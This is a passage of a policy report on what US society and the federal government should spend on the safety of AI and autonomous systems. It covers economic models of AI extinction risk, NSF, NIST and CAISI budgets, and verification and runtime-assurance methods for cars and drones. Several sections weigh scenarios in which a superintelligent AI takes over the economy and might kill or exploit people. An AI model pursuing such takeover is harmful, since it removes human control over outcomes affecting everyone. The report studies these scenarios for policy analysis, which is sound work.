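The mismatch appears to come from the units. Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption, but people in the model give up part of their consumption for ten years. A life is therefore worth 18 ten-year periods of consumption. Using 18 instead of 180 in the short formula lowers the answer from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%, or about $54 billion a year. In the full model, the same change reduces the best baseline budget to zero, and it stays at zero until the starting risk passes about 2.4%. At a starting risk of 5%, the lower of the survey's two medians, the best budget is about 8% of GDP.

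Even $54 billion a year would be six times what Congress gave all of NSF for fiscal 2026. For a program of more ordinary size, it's simpler to ask how much risk it would have to remove to justify its cost. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A program that cost $1 billion a year for ten years would therefore break even if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 3 in a million. If that chance is 1%, the program would have to remove about 1/3,400 of it.

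On Jones's baseline curve, the same $10 billion would lower the risk by only about 1 in a million, so the program would fail the test. But he drew the curve to describe spending in the trillions. The first few billion might go to problems that are unusually cheap to fix, or to research that finds nothing useful.

### What society would pay to remove the risk entirely

Growiec and Prettner (2026) set aside the question of effectiveness in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title uses a common nickname for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. They imagine AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the main decisions in the economy. People become enormously rich if the AI's goals match human interests and stay that way, but otherwise they may die out, immediately or decades later.

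They calculate the share of consumption that society would give up every year, forever, to be certain of the good outcome. In their main case, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's satisfaction, the formula is

share = 1 − e^(−ρΔW)

ΔW is the welfare that society expects to lose because of the risk, and ρ is the rate at which it discounts the future. If ρ is 3% and AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year, society would pay 87.5% of its consumption each year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The share is so high partly because people would lose an extraordinarily wealthy future. If AI raised growth to only 5% a year, society would pay 71%.

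These percentages are upper limits on what safety could be worth, because the calculation assumes that the spending eliminates the risk, which no research program can guarantee. Growiec and Prettner also consider not building such AI. Under the assumption they think more realistic, that people gain less from extra wealth once they are rich, society should build it only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%.

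They also conclude that society should pay at least 10% of its consumption each year even if the risk is as low as Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who dismisses the danger, believes. This conclusion uses a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, but both chances apply only after AI has taken over. In the scenario they match to LeCun's view, a takeover has only a 0.5% chance, which makes the overall risk about 0.01%. With that overall risk and the same growth and discount rates, their formula gives about 0.14% of consumption, or roughly $27 billion a year for the United States.

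### Disagreement about the risk

All these results depend on a probability that nobody can measure. Growiec and Prettner list estimates from below 0.01% to above 95% and decline to choose among them.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions both the comparison with Covid and the survey. He points out that Covid killed identifiable people and that the cost of fighting it was well defined. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the money would buy. He suggests climate change as another comparison. Its trends are easier to predict and its disasters more concrete, yet the United States spends only about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on preventing it. That spending shows what voters have accepted so far, which may be more or less than they should spend.

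Researchers are also poor at estimating small probabilities, and the wording of a question can change their answers. Lashkari quotes Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many of the survey's questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction. Jones's baseline of 1% is well below the survey's medians, which allows for some exaggeration. But if the true risk were 0.1%, the optimal spending in his model would be zero.

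In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) argues that work such as Jones's takes the harm for granted. Even an AI system far stronger than people and indifferent to their welfare might do better by trading with them than by robbing or killing them. If several systems competed, people could move away from the worst one. A single system without rivals would benefit from keeping people productive, because it could keep taking part of what they made. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the system nor leave, and that the system gives little weight to the future.

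Thompson's argument works only while people produce something useful to the system. Growiec and Prettner assume that machines will do all valuable work better than people, and such a system might have little reason to keep people alive. Neither side has evidence from a system of this kind, so Thompson's argument supports using a lower probability but doesn't show how much lower.

Uncertainty about the risk can favor spending more. Lashkari suggests that a cautious society might choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability. If a 5% risk is plausible, that society would spend more than one that settled on 1%. But applying the same caution to the effectiveness of the spending could favor spending less, because it is also plausible that the money would achieve nothing.

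### Too few researchers and diminishing returns

A large budget is useful only if there are enough researchers to spend it well. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that in 2022 about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The field has grown since, but $54 billion a year would have been $135 million for each of those 400 people. Even 20,000 researchers would have $2.7 million each. If Congress provided this much in one year, much of it would probably go to higher salaries for the same people or to weak projects.

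This is a reason to increase a budget gradually and to spend some of the early money on training. It is a weaker objection to programs of ordinary size. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year including equipment, the $100 million road-safety program would employ 40 people for five years. Computing power can also replace some labor. Growiec and Prettner describe the AI industry's main plan as using AI systems to do alignment research on their successors. If that works, money could buy more research without proportionally more scientists, but people would need to be able to trust the results.

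More researchers would not help if the best ideas already had funding. Returns usually fall as a budget grows, so the average return can be excellent even when the return on the last dollar is poor. If the first $100 million of the road-safety program has a 10% chance of success, it is worth $520 million. If a second $100 million raises the chance to 11%, the whole program is worth $572 million and costs $200 million, but the second $100 million adds only $52 million of benefit.

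Jones's model assumes that returns fall smoothly as spending rises. The first year's worth of GDP removes half of the removable risk, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. Research may not follow this pattern. A field can spend years without a useful result and then find a method that makes all later work cheaper. A small program could also be worth funding because researchers could learn from it whether a larger one would succeed. The model omits this benefit because it treats spending as a single decision.

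### From society's spending to the federal budget

Jones's percentages cover lost output as well as research budgets. Most of the "spending" on Covid was output that people gave up by limiting what they did, and mitigation of AI risk could take the same form. Jones suggests slowing AI development while investing in safety research, or concentrating on AI for narrow purposes such as medicine. If a delay in releasing new AI systems reduced output by $300 billion, this would count as 1% of GDP spent on mitigation even if no money went to research. Jones doesn't estimate how much of the total should go to research.

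Lashkari doubts that spending on safety can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, because most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. He estimates that AI investment was about 1% of US GDP at the time. Jones's baseline of 15.8% would have been roughly 16 times that, an amount easier to imagine as output lost by slowing AI development than as research grants.

The totals also include spending by all of society, not just the federal government. Growiec and Prettner calculate what a well-meaning planner would do for all humanity, and Jones's typical person represents all of society. If society should spend $54 billion a year and companies already usefully spend $10 billion, the shortfall is $44 billion. Grants could cover part of it, and regulation or liability could lead companies to cover the rest.

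If American research made AI safer everywhere, foreign governments would share the benefit without paying. The spending could still be worthwhile for the United States, because the break-even figure of 3 in a million counts only American lives. But the research would have to change what developers in other countries do. Growiec and Prettner warn that coordination within one country would fail if China and others did not take part.

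Jones ends his paper by asking whether the government should tax graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do much of the computing for AI, and use the revenue to fund safety research. He also suggested the tax to Stanford GSB (2026) as one way to slow the race between AI companies. A chip tax would make racing a little more expensive and take the money from the companies that create the risk. If American companies bought $200 billion of AI chips in a year, a 1% tax would raise $2 billion.

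Jones does not propose a rate for the tax or work out the details, some of which would be awkward. The tax would fall equally on a hospital that uses GPUs to read scans and on a company that trains a powerful AI agent. Companies might avoid it by putting their computers abroad. And if the tax did slow chip purchases, it would raise less money for research.

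## How much does the federal government spend on this research now?

The federal budget has no separate line for research on deploying autonomous systems safely. For fiscal 2025, the broad categories that contain it total about $3 billion. The few programs that clearly exist for safety add up to about $24 million. A few hundred million dollars is a reasonable guess at the true amount, but no one can confirm it from the published figures.

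### Where autonomous systems appear in the budget

The National Science and Technology Council divides federal computing research into 12 categories in its May 2026 budget supplement. Most research on autonomous systems belongs to three of them, whose funding is shown here in millions of dollars.

| Category | 2024 actual | 2025 estimated | 2026 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
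| Robotics and autonomous systems | 500.2 | 427.9 | 278.7 |
| Networked physical systems | 215.9 | 252.2 | 91.5 |
| Total | 2,953.1 | 3,037.5 | 2,204.2 |

Research on an AI agent that pays invoices would come under the artificial intelligence category, as would new learning methods, protection against hackers, public datasets and partnerships with companies. The category also includes AI for particular fields. The Department of Agriculture, for example, reports $102 million for 2025, more than twice as much as NIST, and presumably spends most of it on AI for farms and forests.

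The robotics category covers robots that work beside people, explore the deep sea, assist surgeons or inspect bridges, along with safety standards for them. The Department of War accounts for about two-thirds of the 2025 total. The department's share doesn't include DARPA, which reports its budget separately and lists nothing under robotics. If DARPA pays for research on safe drones, the money appears elsewhere in the tables.

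Networked physical systems include medical devices, factory equipment and power grids. This category also covers "assured autonomy", which means building autonomous systems that engineers can show are dependable.

The Department of Transportation lists no money under robotics and $4 million in the other two categories for 2025, about a tenth of 1% of the total. This covers only its aviation, highway and railroad agencies, not NHTSA, so the tables leave out any research NHTSA funds.

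The next table adds the three categories together for each agency, again in millions of dollars.

| Agency | 2025 estimated | 2026 requested |
|---|---|---|
| Department of War, with DARPA | 1,064.2 | 794.4 |
| NSF | 732.9 | 467.6 |
| Department of Energy | 563.2 | 419.6 |
| National Institutes of Health | 327.7 | 194.9 |
| Department of Agriculture | 111.0 | 100.0 |
| NIST | 65.7 | 62.0 |
| Department of Transportation | 4.0 | 4.5 |
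| All others | 168.8 | 161.2 |

Military agencies account for just over a third of this spending. Some of their research would also help civilians, such as a way to land a drone after a motor fails. Other work, such as keeping a weapon on target when an enemy jams its signals, would be of little use for delivery drones.

The 2026 request was 27% below the 2025 total and included a 64% cut to networked physical systems. The council says the requests were lower mainly because agencies tend to spend more on computing research than they request and because they were looking for savings. Congress then rejected the proposed cut to NSF, so the 2025 figures are probably a better guide to current spending than the 2026 ones.

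### The upper bound

The three categories total $3,037.5 million for 2025, which is an upper bound on federal spending on this research. The actual figure is lower because most projects in these categories are clearly not safety research. For example, helping a robot explore the sea floor faster improves its capability rather than its safety, and a farm program that uses AI to predict crop yields has little to do with accidents.

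One way to get a lower figure is to count only the aims closely related to safety among those the council lists under each category. These include two of the six aims for artificial intelligence (making AI systems secure and controllable, and developing standards and tests), two of the five for robotics (safe teamwork with people, and testing standards), and two of the five for networked physical systems (safety and security, and standards). If each category's money were spread evenly over its aims, these six would receive about $1.06 billion.

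Even that figure is probably too high. Agencies do not report spending by aim, and nothing suggests that they divide it evenly. Research on teamwork between people and robots also aims to make the robots more efficient, and the tests for AI systems measure performance as well as danger.

The $3 billion also leaves out some relevant research. Agencies reported another $1.7 billion of AI-related work in 2025 under other categories, such as cybersecurity and data analysis. Adding it would raise the upper bound to about $4.8 billion. But more than half of the $1.7 billion comes from the National Institutes of Health, and much of that is for analyzing large data sets.

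### The lower bound

A lower bound on spending includes only programs that clearly exist for safety. The supplement contains one good candidate, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies work-related injuries and illness. It reported $5.6 million for robotics and $8.1 million for AI in 2025. The administration requested nothing for either in 2026.

The other program that might count is CAISI, NIST's center for testing AI models, formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Funding for the two programs totals about $24 million, although the figures are from different years. NSF's program on safe learning-enabled systems is archived, so it adds nothing to the total.

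This figure is too low because it excludes safety research funded through general programs. For example, the lower bound does not include an ordinary NSF robotics grant that a university team uses to study how a car can detect a failed sensor. It also excludes a national laboratory's work on controlling AI models when that work is part of a larger computing project.

Some of the $24 million may not be safety research either. CAISI also compares American AI models with Chinese ones and tracks how fast the technology is improving. If it runs the same tests on every new model, that work could count as routine testing rather than research.

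### Between the two

The upper bound is more than 100 times the lower bound, so the answer depends almost entirely on what share of spending in the three categories goes to safety research. The total is about $30 million if that share is 1% and about $304 million if it is 10%.

The guess of a few hundred million dollars assumes that safety's share is roughly a tenth. Safety appears in the descriptions of all three categories, so 1% looks low, but most of the work they describe would make systems more capable. Officials could replace this guess with an estimate by reading a random sample of grants and classifying each by its main aim. They would disagree about how to classify some grants, but their estimates probably wouldn't differ by a factor of 100.

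On any of these assumptions, spending is tiny compared with the economy. Many of Jones's simulations exceeded 1 percent of GDP, which is about $300 billion a year. That is roughly 100 times the upper bound and more than 12,000 times the lower one. The comparison exaggerates the gap in research funding, because Jones's totals cover much more than public research.

### What Congress provided for 2026

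Congress gave NIST $1.847 billion for fiscal 2026 and rejected a proposed $150 million cut to its research and standards work, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. NIST's total was up from $1.157 billion the year before, but $663 million of the 2026 money was for projects that members of Congress had chosen, many of them outside NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell slightly, from $857 million to $844 million.

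A statement that accompanied the 2026 law directed at least $55 million to NIST's research and measurement work on AI. Up to $10 million of this was for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million and still follow the instructions.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives slightly higher figures, with $56 million for AI in 2026 and an existing base of $11 million for CAISI. NIST has also been slow to commit its AI money. It obligated $38.2 million in 2025, when Congress had provided $51 million. It planned to obligate $70 million in 2026, more than that year's appropriation, largely by using leftover funds.

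Other governments have created institutes to test advanced AI. In 2023 Britain announced £100 million, then about $125 million, for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, for a similar institute. These were founding sums, so current spending may differ. Canada's yearly amount was about 70 percent of CAISI's $10 million, though the American economy is more than ten times the size of Canada's.

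### The proposed expansion of CAISI

The administration wants to cut NIST's total budget by more than half in fiscal 2027, to $854 million, but raise its AI funding to $73 million. The whole increase would go to CAISI. NIST puts CAISI's new total at $27 million, while Gates and Szakal put it at $28 million. The difference seems to be an inflation adjustment of about $0.9 million, which NIST counts separately.

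About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, including tests of whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models, intended to promote AI "that protects free speech and American values". The first purpose fits the definition of safety research fairly well, at least where CAISI has to invent the tests, while the second fits only in part.

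CAISI would fill 34 new positions, most of them for scientists and engineers on salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000. It would publish eight reports on advanced AI models in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029 instead of five. The extra $16 million would be a lot to spend on four more reports alone in the first year, but it would also pay for better testing methods that other laboratories could use.

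The plan doesn't mention self-driving cars or delivery drones. A bigger CAISI would help mainly with AI agents and the models inside them, and the rest of NIST would have less money for physical machines. The same request would cut NIST's research on advanced manufacturing from $43.4 million to $35.9 million.

### Putting CAISI into law

No law establishes CAISI as a permanent office, so a future administration could close it or give it a different job. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill that would establish CAISI in law, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363). The bill was part of a bipartisan package, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

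The House Science Committee put off a decision on CAISI's funding. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise CAISI's authorized funding to $100 million and then withdrew it, according to the committee's record of the meeting. He also withdrew an amendment to let CAISI hire enough technical experts to do its work. The committee adopted an amendment that tells CAISI to assess trends in "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development".

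Even an authorization of $100 million would not have provided any money, because Congress would still have had to appropriate it. The bill would benefit research mainly by making CAISI harder to abolish, which might help it recruit scientists and plan studies that last several years.

At the same meeting, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would establish a national resource of computing power and data for AI researchers. University teams could use it to study models too expensive for them to run now. The Senate has its own bill on CAISI, S. 3952, which pairs the center with voluntary standards and places to test AI systems.

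### The bills for fiscal 2027

The House and Senate appropriations committees have both rejected most of the President's proposed cuts to NSF. They have been less generous to NIST.

| | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill | 2027 Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion | $7.0 billion | $8.83 billion |
| NIST | $1.85 billion | $854 million | $1.30 billion | $1.1 billion |
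| NIST laboratory programs | $844 million | $729 million | $725 million | No figure given |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | $27 million | No figure given | No figure given |

The Senate figure for NIST comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a short summary that gives no separate amount for CAISI. The House total for NIST looks larger, but about $275 million of it is for community projects. House appropriators proposed slightly less for NIST's own laboratories than the President did. Their proposal for the laboratories is $119 million below the 2026 level, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*.

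If CAISI got its full increase under the House bill, NIST's other laboratory programs would have to take an even larger cut. In April, a group of House members asked appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work, including testing, security and research on how AI models reach their answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published the members' request as *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*.

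Committees can also steer research without giving it a budget. House appropriators praised NSF's investments in AI and encouraged the agency to support research on how AI affects society, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). COSSA represents social scientists, who would do much of that research. NSF can ignore the encouragement, since no specific funding depends on it.

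### The December 11 deadline

Neither 2027 bill has become law. If the current continuing resolution expired on December 11 without a replacement, federal agencies would face their third funding lapse of the year (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

On December 8, House appropriators from both parties released a bill to extend federal funding through March 19, 2027. It would provide full-year budgets only for Congress and for military construction and veterans' affairs (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). NSF, NIST and the Defense Department would stay at their current funding levels (Smith, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*, 2026).

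Senate leaders wanted a much larger package that also included defense policy and a farm bill. Rosenberg (2026) wrote in *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill* that the outcome was "entirely unclear" on December 8. On the morning of December 9, the two chambers were still pursuing different plans, and the House had scheduled a vote for later that day, according to CBS News' *House and Senate push ahead with different plans to avoid government shutdown* (2026).

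The House plan would leave CAISI without its increase until at least March 19, when almost half the fiscal year will have passed. Congress can make exceptions for particular programs, and the White House asked for several in November. Smith mentions requests for a moon program and missile defense, neither of which the House bill granted in full. Democrats take control of the House on January 3, so a new Congress would settle the 2027 science budgets.

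The House bill would also continue to block the Office of Management and Budget from carrying out a proposed rule on how agencies award grants. Critics say the rule would give political appointees control over decisions that now depend on scientific merit. The rule matters for safety research at any level of funding, because a laboratory that fears losing its grant for political reasons may avoid long projects.

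### Money that NSF did not commit

NSF obligated $6.4 billion for research in fiscal 2026, about 23% less than the $8.3 billion of the year before. The figures come from Grant Witness, a project that tracks federal grants, and appear in the American Institute of Physics newsletter *Science Policy This Week* (2026). NSF made 6,218 awards, compared with 8,647 in 2025 and 10,937 in 2024.

The number of awards fell faster than total funding, so the average award rose from about $960,000 to just over $1 million. In 2026, 43% fewer projects won grants than in 2024. Funding fewer projects is a particular problem in a young field, where nobody yet knows which methods will work and it makes sense to try many.

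NSF said it had "carried over funds to invest in agency priorities" that match the administration's wider plans. Nature had earlier reported that NSF was holding back about $1 billion for the Grand Research Challenges, an initiative of the White House science office. In August, the Office of Management and Budget estimated that NSF would carry $1.7 billion of research money into fiscal 2027.

NSF has two years to spend its research appropriations, but AIP notes that the agency doesn't usually carry over so much. Some of the money could go to safety research if the White House initiative includes any.

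Noam Ross, a co-founder of Grant Witness, told AIP that the contrast with the National Institutes of Health, which committed all its money, shows how much the restrictions in Congress's appropriations bills matter. If he is right, a larger appropriation for safety research might achieve little unless Congress also told the agency when to spend it.

If NSF's funding for AI, robotics and networked physical systems fell by the same 23%, these areas lost about $170 million, seven times the lower bound for all federal spending on safety research. The loss may have been smaller for AI agents than for physical machines, since the administration proposed in its 2026 request to cut NSF's AI research by 25%, its robotics research by 65% and its work on networked physical systems by 72%.

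## How can anyone show that a self-driving car, drone or robot is safe enough?

Before a driverless car carries passengers, its maker should be able to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers can already make such a case for an electronic brake that responds to a driver's foot. In a briefing for researchers, DARPA contrasted this with a car that brakes by itself when a neural network detects an obstacle, for which nobody could give the same assurance. A neural network is a program that works by combining many values learned in training.

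Evidence of safety can come from the car's driving record, from mathematical proof, from a backup controller that takes over when there is danger, or from software that detects unfamiliar conditions. Federal programs have paid for research on all four.

### Miles without a death

Suppose a car has a probability p of killing someone in any given mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is tiny. This chance falls to 5% when

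e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives pn = ln 20 ≈ 3

A car with a death rate of 3/n per mile or higher would therefore complete n miles without a death at most 5% of the time, so n miles without a death support a rate below 3/n at 95% confidence. By the same rule, a drone company needs about 3 million flights without a serious accident to support a rate below one per million flights.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without killing anyone. By the same formula, that record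 supported only the claim that their death rate was below 230 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 200 times the human rate.

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the national rate in 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement slightly to 272 million miles. If the rate stayed at the 0.99 that NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates for the first quarter of 2026, the requirement would rise to about 303 million, because a self-driving car needs more miles to show that it matches a lower death rate.

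A fleet of 2,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in less than eight months. But a car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, and one twice as safe would have a 22% chance. After one death, the car would need about 430 million miles in total to support the same conclusion about its safety.

Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes much longer. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ is the car's true rate, the number of miles needed is about

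n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of recognizing a car that really is safer. For a car 20% safer than the 2025 rate, the formula gives 11.2 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the self-driving cars about 99, a difference large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The fleet of 2,000 cars would need almost 26 years to drive that far.

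Kalra and Paddock's own figures, based on 2013 rates, show how much easier it is to study common events than rare ones.

| Conclusion to support | Miles, using deaths | Miles, using reported injuries | Miles, using reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
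| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the human death rate were known exactly. That rate is also an average that includes motorcycles, drunk drivers and every kind of road, while a self-driving taxi may cover only the streets of one sunny city. A fair comparison would use human drivers on the same streets, whose death rate may be lower.

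The miles also have to be driven on public roads, so most of the evidence becomes available only after deployment. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" and recommended small pilot programs, other test methods and regulations designed to change as evidence accumulates.

### Software updates, minor crashes and simulation

The 3/n rule assumes that the car stays the same for all n miles. Suppose a fleet drives 25 million miles a month for 11 months without a death, for a total of 275 million. If the company replaced the driving software every month, the latest version has driven only 25 million miles. Those miles support only the claim that its rate is below 12 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 11 times the human rate.

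The company could count the earlier miles if it could show that the updates had not made the car more dangerous. That is easy when an update only changes the color of a passenger's screen, but hard when it retrains the vision network, because training that helps the car recognize cyclists at dusk can also change how it responds to a child in daylight. A federal program could usefully fund research on methods for deciding how much of the old evidence still applies after an update.

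Counting minor crashes is another way to get an answer sooner, but it can mislead if a self-driving car's crashes are more likely to be fatal than a human driver's. In 2013, human drivers had 190 reported crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death for every 174 crashes. A self-driving car with half as many crashes would cause half as many deaths if the same proportion were fatal. But if that car rarely bumped other cars in traffic and occasionally failed to see a pedestrian at full speed, one in 60 of its crashes might be fatal. It would then cause 1.58 deaths per 100 million miles, more than human drivers.

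Minor crashes help show how safe a self-driving car is only if they predict severe ones. Researchers can't simply use the ratio of minor to severe crashes among human drivers, who make different mistakes. The crash data that self-driving companies publish could help establish a ratio for self-driving cars, but only after enough severe crashes have occurred to measure it.

Simulation can cover a billion miles without endangering anyone, but it measures how a car performs in the simulator, which may differ from how it performs on real roads. Researchers can save time by simulating only rare, dangerous scenes and then adjusting for how rare they are. Suppose a simulated car hits an overturned truck in one of every 1,000 scenes that contain one, and researchers estimate that real cars meet such a truck once every 10 million miles. They would then estimate one such collision per 10 billion miles.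 If overturned trucks are actually ten times as common, the true collision rate is ten times as high, and more simulation would not reveal the error.

Simulation is more dependable for finding faults than for estimating how often they will kill someone. Researchers on CRASH, an NSF-funded project at the University of Virginia, set out to find rare but realistic scenes that make self-driving software fail, then improve the software so the failures do not recur. NSF is also supporting a project, begun in August 2025, on linked simulators for certifying autonomous vehicles, according to the project list of CPS-VO, an online hub for research on networked physical systems.

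### Proving that a neural network follows a rule

Unlike a test, which covers only the situations someone tries, a mathematical proof can cover every situation within stated limits. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of neural networks for ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. ACAS Xu is a version of ACAS X, a newer alternative to the collision warning system that all large airliners must carry.

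ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Engineers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose safe vertical separation determine which network to use.

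The network scores five possible instructions, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. One instruction is "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can stay on course. The other four are to turn left or right, at either 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

Each network contains 300 units called ReLU nodes. A node adds up weighted values from the layer before it, then passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This switching between two cases makes proofs difficult.

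A much smaller network might have one input, x, and two nodes. One node computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output is the first minus the second. To prove that the output is at least 2 whenever x is between 2 and 3, a program searches for an x in that range that gives an output below 2. Since x is positive, the first node gives x and the second gives 0, so the output equals x and can't be below 2. No counterexample exists, so the rule holds for every number between 2 and 3, including those nobody tested.

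Once each node is fixed as on or off, the rest is ordinary linear algebra. But 300 nodes have 2^300 possible combinations, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex starts without fixing the nodes as on or off. It adjusts the values step by step, narrows the range each node can take, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when it gets stuck. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the nodes was often enough to settle all the others.

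One rule they checked is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and flying towards it. They defined this situation as

- a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- an angle within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead
- a heading within about 2.4 degrees of directly opposite
- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the other aircraft.

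The rule applied to 42 of the networks, and Reluplex proved it for all of them in just under eight hours total. Engineers had earlier tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests could miss a bad answer between two tested points.

The rule catches a gross error, but proving it doesn't show that the advice would prevent a collision, because at those speeds the aircraft would reach each other in less than a second. To show that, researchers would also need to prove how both aircraft move after the advice. The proof assumes that the sensors report the correct distance and speed.

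Reluplex did not prove every rule. It found a case in which one network, after advising a gentle left turn, gave advice that the original table would not have given. Engineers had seen the same discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network. Another rule said that a network would never order a sharp turn when the aircraft were far apart in height. Reluplex ran out of time checking it because the rule covered such a wide range of inputs. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs did not completely rule out numerical errors.

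In the worst case, each extra node can double the work of verifying a network, and a network that interprets camera images can have millions of nodes. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), a later paper by members of the same team, identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on the approach. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a way to verify convolutional networks, which are widely used for images.

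Even a much faster verification program would need a precisely defined rule to prove. An engineer can define "an aircraft 1,500 feet ahead" with a few numbers, but nobody has a formula that covers every image of a pedestrian and no other image. NSF began funding a project on "verifiable sensor rich systems" in August 2025.

Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex at Stanford and acknowledged partial support from Intel. They thanked a Federal Aviation Administration official for comments but named no federal grant. Intel's support is evidence that companies will sometimes help fund basic safety research that their competitors can use.

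DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes federally funded work by HRL Laboratories on a small Army vehicle that used lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The researchers proved that the learned software for separating the ground from obstacles had certain mathematical properties, then had the vehicle follow a planned path around real obstacles.

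### A simple controller that can take over

Another approach, called runtime assurance, is to pair a learned controller that nobody can prove safe with a simpler one that engineers can trust. A monitor switches between the two. In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) built a programming system for runtime assurance and used it on a drone patrolling a simulated city.

Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at its top speed of 10 meters per second. The safe controller needs 5 meters to stop the drone, and the monitor checks the drone's position every tenth of a second.

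1. The learned controller steers the drone towards its next target.
2. At each check, the monitor calculates where the drone could be 0.2 seconds later under the worst possible command. In this case it could be 2 meters closer to the wall.
3. If that would leave less than the 5 meters needed to stop, the monitor switches to the safe controller. The switch therefore happens at the first check within 7 meters of the wall.
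4. The safe controller brakes and moves the drone away from the wall.
5. When no command could bring the drone back into danger within 0.2 seconds, the monitor returns control to the learned controller.

The monitor looks two intervals ahead because danger may begin almost one interval before a check, and the safe controller may need up to one more interval to take over. If the drone is 7.1 meters away at one check, the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge. At the next check, the drone is 6.1 meters away and the monitor switches. The safe controller takes over with at least 5.1 meters left, which is enough.

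Desai and colleagues proved that a drone will stay in the safe region if it meets their conditions. The only condition on the learned controller is that its commands fall within a known range. A company could therefore retrain that controller without proving everything again, which would solve part of the problem with software updates.

Runtime assurance also slowed the drone less than relying only on the safe controller. In one test, the drone flew a course in 10 seconds with only the fast controller, but it sometimes collided. It took 14 seconds with runtime assurance and 24 seconds with only the safe controller.

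In 104 hours of simulated drone flight, covering about 1,500 kilometers, safe controllers took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times. The drone still crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the monitor had correctly ordered the switch to the safe controller, but the computer did not run that controller in time. The proof assumed that the software would run on time, which the computer's ordinary operating system did not guarantee. Desai and colleagues believed that an operating system designed for strict deadlines would prevent these crashes, but left that for later work.

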